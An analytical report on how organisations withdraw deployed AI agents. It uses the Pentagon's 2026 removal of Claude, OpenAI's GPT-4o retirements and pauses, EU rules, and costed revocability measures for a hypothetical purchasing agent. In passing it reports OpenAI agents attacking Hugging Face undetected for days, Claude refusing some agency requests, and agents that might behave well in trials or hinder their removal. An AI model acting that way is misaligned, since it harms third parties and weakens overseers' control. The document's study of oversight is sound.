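The Pentagon reported finishing in October 2026, although one estimate had suggested that it could not finish in six months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, which from March 2026 would have meant finishing between March and September 2027. Either the Pentagon sped up its reviews or much of the work did not need a full review. Saunders's estimate was for replacing systems in general and may not apply when only the model inside an approved platform changes.

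Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran away from Anthropic's products. So for those operations, at least a quarter of the six months would pass before the transition began.

### When use actually ended

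Officials and users disagree about how much the Pentagon still relied on Claude in September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the transition was complete. He said all the work involving Maven or Palantir had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

On 5 October the BBC reported a different account from several people, who said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They also said that Claude was embedded in Maven. If Claude was still running in Maven in late September, Michael's statement about it was wrong.

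Both accounts could be partly right. Palantir may have moved its main software to other models while some Maven users still reached Claude by another route. Michael didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% could have included some of the heaviest users. He had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to report good progress. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may not have known the latest state of the systems.

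The evidence indicates that some use continued past both deadlines, since Michael said on 10 September that the work was unfinished. It is less clear when Claude left Maven. The only source for the final date is a statement the Pentagon made after the BBC asked about continued use.

A board could face the same uncertainty after ordering a withdrawal. The operator might report that 90% of purchasing had moved off the agent, counting by number of orders, while the agent still handled the few large contracts that made up half the spending.

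### What the courts changed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all business with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of that case.

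The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two disputed uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

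No court required the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts lawfully, and the other designation stayed in force throughout. But the lawsuits make the timing hard to interpret, because every ruling for Anthropic gave staff who hoped to keep Claude another reason to wait. Lin's final decision came exactly six months after the announcement, and Hegseth had said the transition would be over by that day. The Pentagon declared the removal complete ten days after its victory in Washington.

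The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the order, and made any interruption more dangerous. Pressure from the top probably sped up the withdrawal. One official told Reuters that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". So the seven months don't show how long a willing organisation would need in peacetime with no lawsuit, or how long a reluctant one would take if nobody were watching.

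Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the September ruling, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would have to choose Claude again, and it now has other suppliers whose models its staff have learned to use.

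### What removal cost

Only scattered details are known about how the withdrawal affected the Pentagon. In some cases staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, and developers faced losing the agents they had built. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Saunders expected a substantial cost for new models, as well as a loss of productivity.

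Users also had to learn how the new models fail. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's old mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, because they had built the most around Claude and knew its faults best. Like the wholesaler's prompts and integrations, this knowledge makes switching harder, but it is also dangerous because nobody notices it is out of date until an error gets through.

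The new models may have made up for some of this. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own policy and the contractor was complaining about it, so neither opinion is enough to show which model is better. But rival models also improved between March and September. Leaving can therefore become easier for a principal while it waits, if better replacements come on the market faster than its own dependence grows.

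Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon doesn't bear these losses, so they aren't part of its exit cost. They could still make later withdrawals more expensive if AI suppliers respond by asking the government for guarantees or higher prices.

### Supplier cooperation and leftover software

The Pentagon needed Anthropic's help, or at least its consent, during the withdrawal. Hegseth's order relied on the company continuing to provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal. A principal that declares its supplier untrustworthy and then depends on it for half a year is taking an obvious risk, though a smaller one if the supplier can't reach the running system.

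The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not view the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic therefore could not end the deployment remotely, either to sabotage the Pentagon or to help it stop using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously the possibility that restricted models might shut down during a military operation. A model can stop being useful without its developer intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to resolve the problem. Testing a model before use can reveal some of these refusals, but a principal can't test every request it will make over two years.

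Removing the model also leaves behind whatever it helped to make. Defence contractors had supplied the government with products they had created with Anthropic's technology, and a list of places where Claude is installed won't include code that Claude only helped to write. Such code is residual authority if it places orders or sends messages on a schedule.

### When developers stop their own models

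A developer that hosts a model can stop it for every user at once. OpenAI did so on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI let paying customers use it again.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT lasted. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users had moved to newer models on their own in the six months between the two attempts. By offering both models side by side from the beginning, OpenAI could have found out in advance how many people would object. Both times, outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI withdrew only one way of using the model.

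In 2026 developers also stopped models because of safety concerns. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after launching it in June. In a July post, OpenAI described pausing an internal model built for long tasks. In August it announced that it would pause part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September it said it would pause training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

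Pausing an internal model is easier than revoking a customer's agent, because no outside firm's purchasing depends on the model and the developer can restart it with everything in place. The developer loses research time during a pause, but a pause provides little evidence of how difficult or expensive it is to withdraw a deployed agent. It also doesn't settle whether the model's authority will lapse or who will do its work.

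| Withdrawal | Who decided | How fast | Main cost to users | What remained | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | President and defence secretary | About seven months | New workflows, security reviews, work by hand | Software made with Claude | Not by late November 2026 |
| Claude at civilian agencies | President | Hours to days in several agencies | Sudden loss of access | Dependencies to trace afterwards | In part, for example at NASA |
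| GPT-4o in August 2025 | OpenAI | The same day | Familiar habits and prompts | Access for programmers | Within days, for paying users |
| GPT-4o in February 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks after the announcement | The same, for far fewer people | Access for programmers | No |
| OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 | OpenAI | A two-week pause | None directly | The models themselves | Yes |

None of these speeds includes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, which can be days. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not recognise that its own agents were probably responsible and move to contain them until 20 July. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, even though OpenAI has far more expertise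 than almost any customer.

If a fault went unnoticed for nine days, the wholesaler's agent would place roughly 250 orders in that time. The time taken to notice a fault adds to the exit time, so a firm that needs nine days to notice one is exposed for at least that long, even if it can revoke its agent in an hour.

### How much carries over to multi-year tasks

The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years, as long as the wholesaler's mandate, so the case shows how people build procedures around a model in that time. But the staff Claude helped had kept their jobs, so an analyst who lost it could go back to Excel. The wholesaler would have to recruit buyers and reconstruct the agent's dealings as well as reconnect software, which nobody at the Pentagon had to do on a comparable scale.

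Claude's removal also didn't test what happens when an agent leaves commitments behind. Kahn described Claude as mostly giving people information, with no means of acting on the outside world. It would have left few scheduled payments or half-finished negotiations to trace, and it would have had few ways to hinder its own removal if it had been inclined to.

Other circumstances made the Pentagon slower than most firms would be. A wholesaler, which doesn't need clearance for classified networks and isn't fighting a war, could perhaps connect another company's agent within weeks. Seven months is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for a long-horizon deployment, and it would be a mistake to plan on it as the exit time.

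The Pentagon also replaced Claude mainly with other companies' models. It stopped depending on one supplier but probably became more dependent on language models overall. GPT-4o's users mostly moved to newer models. These cases suggest that organisations can change models within months when good substitutes exist. They provide almost no evidence about returning a whole function from AI to people, which the wholesaler might have to do if it came to distrust all the available agents for the same reason.

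The publicly known withdrawals are probably unusual. The Pentagon's became known because of a political quarrel, and GPT-4o's because millions of people used ChatGPT. A firm that replaces an agent without trouble has no reason to announce it, and one that depends too heavily on its agent to remove it may never order a withdrawal, and so would not appear among these cases.

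## Arrangements that keep a deployment revocable

The Pentagon had to get replacements for Claude approved while it was removing Claude. A principal can do much of this work before it wants to end a deployment. It usually needs more than one arrangement. For example, a board that sets an expiry date on its agent's mandate also needs to keep its buyers and have someone report to it on how well the agent is doing.

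### Mandates that end unless renewed

The wholesaler's board could give its agent eight three-month mandates instead of one lasting 24 months. Each would lapse unless the board voted to renew it. If the board couldn't agree or postponed the question, it would lose the agent, whereas under a standing mandate the agent would stay. This helps counter the reluctance to stop, because nobody has to propose abandoning something the firm has already paid for.

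How often the mandate should expire depends on what a review costs and how much damage a fault does in the meantime. Suppose a review costs $c$, the firm expects $f$ serious faults a year, and each fault costs $m$ a month until a review finds it. With $n$ months between reviews, a fault runs for $n/2$ months on average, so the yearly cost is

$$\frac{12c}{n}+\frac{fmn}{2}$$

which is lowest at $n=\sqrt{24c/(fm)}$. If a review costs €5,000, a fault appears once in four years, and it costs €40,000 a month, the best interval is about three and a half months. Quarterly reviews then cost €35,000 a year, counting both the reviews and the faults. Monthly and yearly reviews both cost €65,000. The formula assumes that every review finds the fault. A board that renews without looking pays for the meetings and gets nothing.

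Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to permissions. They would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine work that people can easily reverse. For high-stakes work, it would get permissions only when needed and only for the duration of the task. They also propose "liability firebreaks", which are stopping points in long chains of delegation. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for what agents further down the chain do, or halt and ask the human principal for a new transfer of authority. A purchasing agent can't pay compensation itself, so the first option would work only if its supplier agreed to pay.

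An expiry date gives the board a chance to end the deployment, but if the shelves would be empty a week later, the board will renew the mandate whatever the review finds. It helps to reduce the agent's authority in steps. For the first 30 days after expiry, for example, the agent could still reorder existing products but sign nothing new. The board also has to stop the agent from signing contracts that outlast its mandate, since a 12-month contract signed in month 2 binds the firm through four renewal votes. The drawback of short mandates is that vendors will hesitate to adapt their systems to an agent that may be gone within months.

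### Delegation in stages

The wholesaler could also widen the agent's authority gradually.

| Months | Agent's share of orders | Largest order without approval | Contracts it may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10% | €2,000 | None |
| 4–9 | 50% | €10,000 | Up to three months |
| 10–24 | 95% | €10,000 | Up to three months |

Capping the agent's share of orders limits how much the firm depends on it, and capping the size of orders limits how much one mistake can cost. The limit on contracts covers actions that are hard to undo. Other hard-to-undo actions, such as dropping a vendor or locking money into an immutable smart contract, could require a person's approval at every stage.

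Tomašev and colleagues would also use reversibility to decide how to respond when something goes wrong midway. The system may automatically hand a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, but should stop at once or call a person if it is irreversible and important. They suggest giving more freedom to agents with a good record, but note that an agent can build one by accepting only easy tasks. The wholesaler's stages have the same weakness. Three months of buying frying pans provide little evidence about how the agent would buy a €120,000 cold store, and a capable agent might behave well during the trial to get wider permissions. It would be safer to widen permissions separately for each kind of purchase.

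Limits on single orders are also easy to get around, even by accident, because 25 orders of €2,000 commit as much money as one of €50,000. The board could therefore cap the total fees it would owe if it withdrew the agent, for example at €15,000, and have the ordering system add them up before each new contract. This limits the exit cost directly, but it doesn't count informal promises, because they appear in no contract.

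Approvals take people's time and attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests approve them without thinking. They want the system to let low-risk steps through and require a justification from the approver when a step is unusual or uncertain. Spending caps need less attention. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, lets a principal sign a mandate that caps what the agent can spend, but it cannot take money back or hold a payment until someone has checked the work.

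### A fallback that people practise

In the table, 5% of orders, or two a day, stay with human buyers permanently. This takes half of one buyer's time and costs about €2,000 a month. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such deliberate inefficiency so that people keep their skills, and suggest giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond their current ability. The wholesaler's buyers should therefore get some of the difficult orders, because reordering pans alone won't keep up the skills they need.

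Keeping the buyers in practice affects only one of the three factors that left the firm with 18% of its capacity in the earlier example. Suppose practice keeps their speed at 90%, the firm replaces one of the two buyers who left and so has four out of five, and the agent places fewer and larger orders, so that a full team could handle 70% of the work. The firm's capacity is then

$$0.9\times0.8\times0.7\approx50\%$$

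or 20 of the 40 daily orders. If the simple reordering program handles the other 20, the firm can cover everything on the day it stops the agent.

Only a drill can show whether these figures are right. The buyers could take over one product group, worth €100,000 a month, for four weeks, with the agent switched off for those products. If they overpay by 5% at the start, the drill costs at most €5,000. After four weeks, the overpayment would be down to 2.5% if it halves every month, but still about 4.5% if it halves every six months. The firm would therefore learn both how far its buyers have fallen behind and how quickly they recover. But a drill on one product group doesn't show whether the buyers could handle every group at once. It can also mislead if the operator picks a quiet month or lets the buyers ask the agent for help.

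*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed that a user should always be able to gracefully shut down an agent and every sub-agent it has started, or halt one category of its actions by, for example, withdrawing its financial credentials. The company that runs the agent and the owner of the data centre should also be able to stop it, in case the user can't or won't. The agent itself would prepare a fallback before acting. For example, if someone stops it after it has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script it launched beforehand tells those two that the meeting may not happen.

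This kind of fallback cleans up a half-finished action but doesn't provide anyone to do the work afterwards. Shavit and colleagues foresaw this larger problem, warning that people could lose the ability to shut an agent down because no viable fallback exists, just as nobody can switch off the banking system or the electric grid without enormous losses. They left open how likely this was and what the early signs would be. To prevent it, they suggested settling in advance how far developers, deployers and users would be responsible for harm that an agent causes after they have lost control of it.

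### Records and permissions that can move

Whoever takes over from the agent needs to know which orders are open, what the agent has promised to whom, and which permissions exist. Tomašev and colleagues propose a standard format for agents to regularly save the state of their work, so that another agent could resume it with little loss. They would combine this with contract terms under which the first agent is paid for the part it has completed.

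For the wholesaler, a monthly export in a format that a person can open would be cheap, perhaps €5,000 in total up to month 15. Making the export useful is harder, because a file can contain every note the agent wrote and still omit why it stopped buying from a certain vendor. To test this, the board could have a buyer who has never worked with the agent place a week's orders from the export alone and list everything she had to ask about. Prompts are less portable than records because staff have fitted them to the way one model behaves, so it helps to write down separately what each prompt is supposed to achieve.

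Permissions are easier to transfer if they never belonged to the agent. If the wholesaler opens every vendor account in its own name and lends the agent access, the accounts remain for the next buyer when the agent is withdrawn. This also gives the firm a complete list of vendors, which the protocol for revoking an agent's authority depends on. Tomašev and colleagues describe access tokens that suit this arrangement. Each holder can add restrictions before passing a token on but can't remove any, so a sub-agent might receive only the right to read one vendor's invoices.

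### A second supplier and agreed break fees

A second AI supplier can shorten the time it takes to exit a deployment. For long or uncertain tasks, Tomašev and colleagues consider a fixed plan inadequate and want principals to be able to switch agents midway. The contract could name a backup agent and its price, and transfer the task automatically if the first agent misses a deadline for proving its progress. They also warn that tasks may bounce between two mediocre agents, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees for frequent switches.

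The second agent has to do some of the work regularly, or the wholesaler will discover in an emergency that the bank never approved it. The wholesaler therefore pays for two sets of connections and probably loses a volume discount. A second agent also gives less protection if both agents run on the same model or on models with similar training. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year. If the faults are independent, the chance that both agents fail is 1%. If a shared model causes six in ten of the faults, the chance is about 6%. A second agent also does not help if the board comes to distrust all the available agents, and it does not preserve the buyers' skills.

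Suppliers and vendors may want compensation if the wholesaler leaves early. Tomašev and colleagues think contracts should include terms for cancellation and for renegotiation after unforeseen events. With an agreed fee, the board at least knows in advance what leaving will cost, and a partner can't name a price when the board is in a hurry. As the earlier calculations showed, though, fees add to the exit cost and grow with doubts about the agent. Reducing the fee as the vendor recovers its investment partly solves this. If €7,500 per vendor declines evenly to zero over 24 months, the 31 vendors are owed about €87,000 in month 15, compared with €232,500 under a constant fee. The board needs to approve any such terms the agent negotiates.

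### A decision by someone who doesn't run the agent

Someone other than the operator should recommend whether to renew the mandate, because the operator's job may depend on renewal. This helps little if that person relies on the operator's figures, as Post Office executives did when they waited for the IT department and Fujitsu to confirm that Horizon's data was reliable.

A reviewer can get figures of her own at a modest price. Suppose she picks 50 of the agent's orders at random and asks other vendors what they would have charged. If the gap between the agent's price and the best quote varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 10%, the average gap over 50 orders has a standard error of

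$$\frac{10\%}{\sqrt{50}}\approx1.4\%$$

An overpayment of 4% would be easy to detect in the larger sample. With only ten orders, the standard error would be 3.2%, and she couldn't distinguish the overpayment from chance. At €100 per quote, the larger sample costs €5,000, the amount assumed for a quarterly review.

The reviewer should also see the results of the fallback drills, because price comparisons won't show whether the agent has made itself hard to replace. The reviewer may also be biased. An outside auditor who hopes to sell further work has reason to find problems, while a director may not want to write off money that her predecessors spent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which an organisation adds a person to the process only so that there is someone to blame. A reviewer without the time, knowledge or power to recommend withdrawal would be in that position.

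### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these arrangements for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design such systems so that the people who oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

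Article 14 does not require that pressing the stop button also cancel the system's permissions at banks or vendors, or that anyone be able to take over its work. It also does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether a purchasing agent has halted safely if its message confirming an order for 40 ovens is still in another company's queue.

As worded in May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to monitor each system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for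 at least six months.

A deployer can realistically meet the duty to suspend only if it can manage without the system, but Article 26 doesn't require an exit plan, a fallback, or that someone other than the operator decide whether to continue. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a long deployment. In month 15, a deployer that kept only the minimum would have no logs from the first eight months, when leaving may have been easiest.

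The two articles do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An agent that buys frying pans probably falls under none of these, but one that also decided which staff to promote might fall under employment.

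Financial firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The law covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Its exit provisions don't mention AI agents, but an agent hosted by an outside company would presumably count as one of the technology services they cover.

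The provisions, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, go well beyond a stop button. For services that support critical or important functions, a financial firm must:

- be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive
- have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically
- identify alternatives, and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house
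- agree on a transition period in which the old provider keeps working while the firm moves

Before signing, the firm must also consider whether the provider would be hard to replace. Every contract for technology services, critical or not, must provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format when the contract ends. The firm must also be able to terminate the contract in certain circumstances, such as a significant breach or evidence of weak security.

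DORA sets no length for the transition period and no frequency for the tests. It doesn't require a bank to have a second provider under contract or a right to terminate without a reason. A bank can also satisfy the exit rules by planning to move from one AI company's agent to another's, so it doesn't have to keep anyone who could do the work by hand. The rules concern the bank's contract with its provider, and they don't require a plan for the promises that an agent has made to third parties in the bank's name.

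### Exit plans in practice

FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports a claim by Copla, a compliance vendor, that most financial institutions consider their exit duties fulfilled once a contract contains termination rights and a notice period. Copla also says that a service an institution has the legal right to terminate can be impossible to move in practice. Copla sells help with this problem, so its claim is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

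The Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude supports the same conclusion, since no court or contract forced it to keep the model. Overlap between the old and new systems probably helped OpenAI retire GPT-4o at the second attempt, though the new models had also improved and fewer people still cared. Neither case offers a comparison between an organisation that had rehearsed its exit and a similar one that hadn't, so they can't show how much rehearsing helps.

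### The wholesaler's exit cost in month 15

Suppose the wholesaler's €250,000 exit cost in month 15 has four parts. The board could have reduced all four by keeping some orders with human buyers, holding drills, limiting cancellation fees and exporting the agent's records every month.

| Part of the exit cost | Without the arrangements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training buyers | €60,000 | €20,000 |
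| Overpaying while buyers relearn the market | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| Cancellation fees | €60,000 | €15,000 |
| Reconstructing open orders and promises | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Total | €250,000 | €85,000 |

The largest saving comes from the buyers, who now overpay by 2% in the first month instead of 5%. Most of the remaining cost also comes from them, since buyers who place two orders a day will never know the market as well as people who place 40. Even with these arrangements, the wholesaler has to accept whatever the agent has ordered, and a vendor that went bankrupt after the agent dropped it won't return. If the sales team has promised customers next-day deliveries that only the agent can arrange, the exit cost is higher than the table shows.

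The exit time also falls, say from three months to one. In the earlier example, a firm that needed three months to leave couldn't justify withdrawing the agent in month 15, even with proof that the agent was overpaying by €40,000 a month. With a one-month exit, the firm can avoid eight months of overpayment, or €320,000, at a cost of €85,000, so it should withdraw the agent if it thinks a fault is more than 27% likely.

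By month 15, the arrangements might have cost €60,000: €30,000 for the buyers' practice, €15,000 for training and drills, €10,000 for lost discounts and extra storage, and €5,000 for the exports. This excludes the quarterly reviews, whose cost is recovered by finding faults sooner. If proof of the fault turns up that month, a firm without the arrangements keeps the agent and loses €360,000 over the rest of the mandate. A firm with them loses €40,000 while it leaves and pays €85,000 in exit costs, a total of €125,000, which is €235,000 less. The arrangements therefore pay for themselves if the chance of such a fault is above about one in four. With one fault every four years, the chance of at least one in 15 months is about 27%, so the arrangements barely pay for themselves.

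### Competitors who skip it

Firms that pay for revocability may lose business to firms that don't. The wholesaler's arrangements cost €4,000 a month, or 0.4% of its purchases. If its profit is 2% of purchases, these costs equal a fifth of its profit, and a rival without them could undercut it on price. A gradual start costs even more. If full delegation saves €100,000 in the first year, the three stages in the table delay or eliminate about €49,000 of that saving.

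Shavit and colleagues call this kind of pressure an adoption race. Agents may succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases that firms under pressure can miss or ignore. In their example, a software company feels forced to let an agent write code without supervision because it believes its competitor does. Eventually every company's code contains serious security flaws, though each company would have preferred to go more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents themselves to compete this way, dropping expensive safety checks to offer lower prices.

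The objection is partly right. If the chance of a serious fault is one in four, three out of four rivals who skip the arrangements will end up better off, and anyone who looks only at the successful ones will conclude that revocability is a waste of money. Where faults are rarer or milder than in the example, a firm that bears the losses itself may be right to skip most of the arrangements.

But the cheapest arrangements, the limit on cancellation fees and the monthly exports, account for perhaps €15,000 of the €60,000 and lower the exit cost by €65,000. A wholesaler in a difficult market could start with those and keep its human buyers in practice only for the products it must not run out of.

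Low exit costs can also let a firm delegate sooner. In the earlier comparison of plans, delegating at once was better than waiting a year only if leaving would cost less than €250,000. A careful board that can leave for less than that can therefore start now and collect the first year's savings instead of waiting. Low exit costs don't help against a rival that starts at once and is lucky.

Rules that bind everyone would remove the rival's advantage. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety floors, which are mandatory checks for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions or handling health data. They worry that poorer users otherwise won't be able to afford safety. DORA does this for exit plans, since every bank under it bears similar costs. The case for such floors is strongest where a failed withdrawal would hurt people outside the firm, because firms don't count those people's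 losses when they decide what to spend on safeguards. It is weaker for a wholesaler that risks mainly its own money. A national or European rule also can't bind competitors who operate elsewhere.
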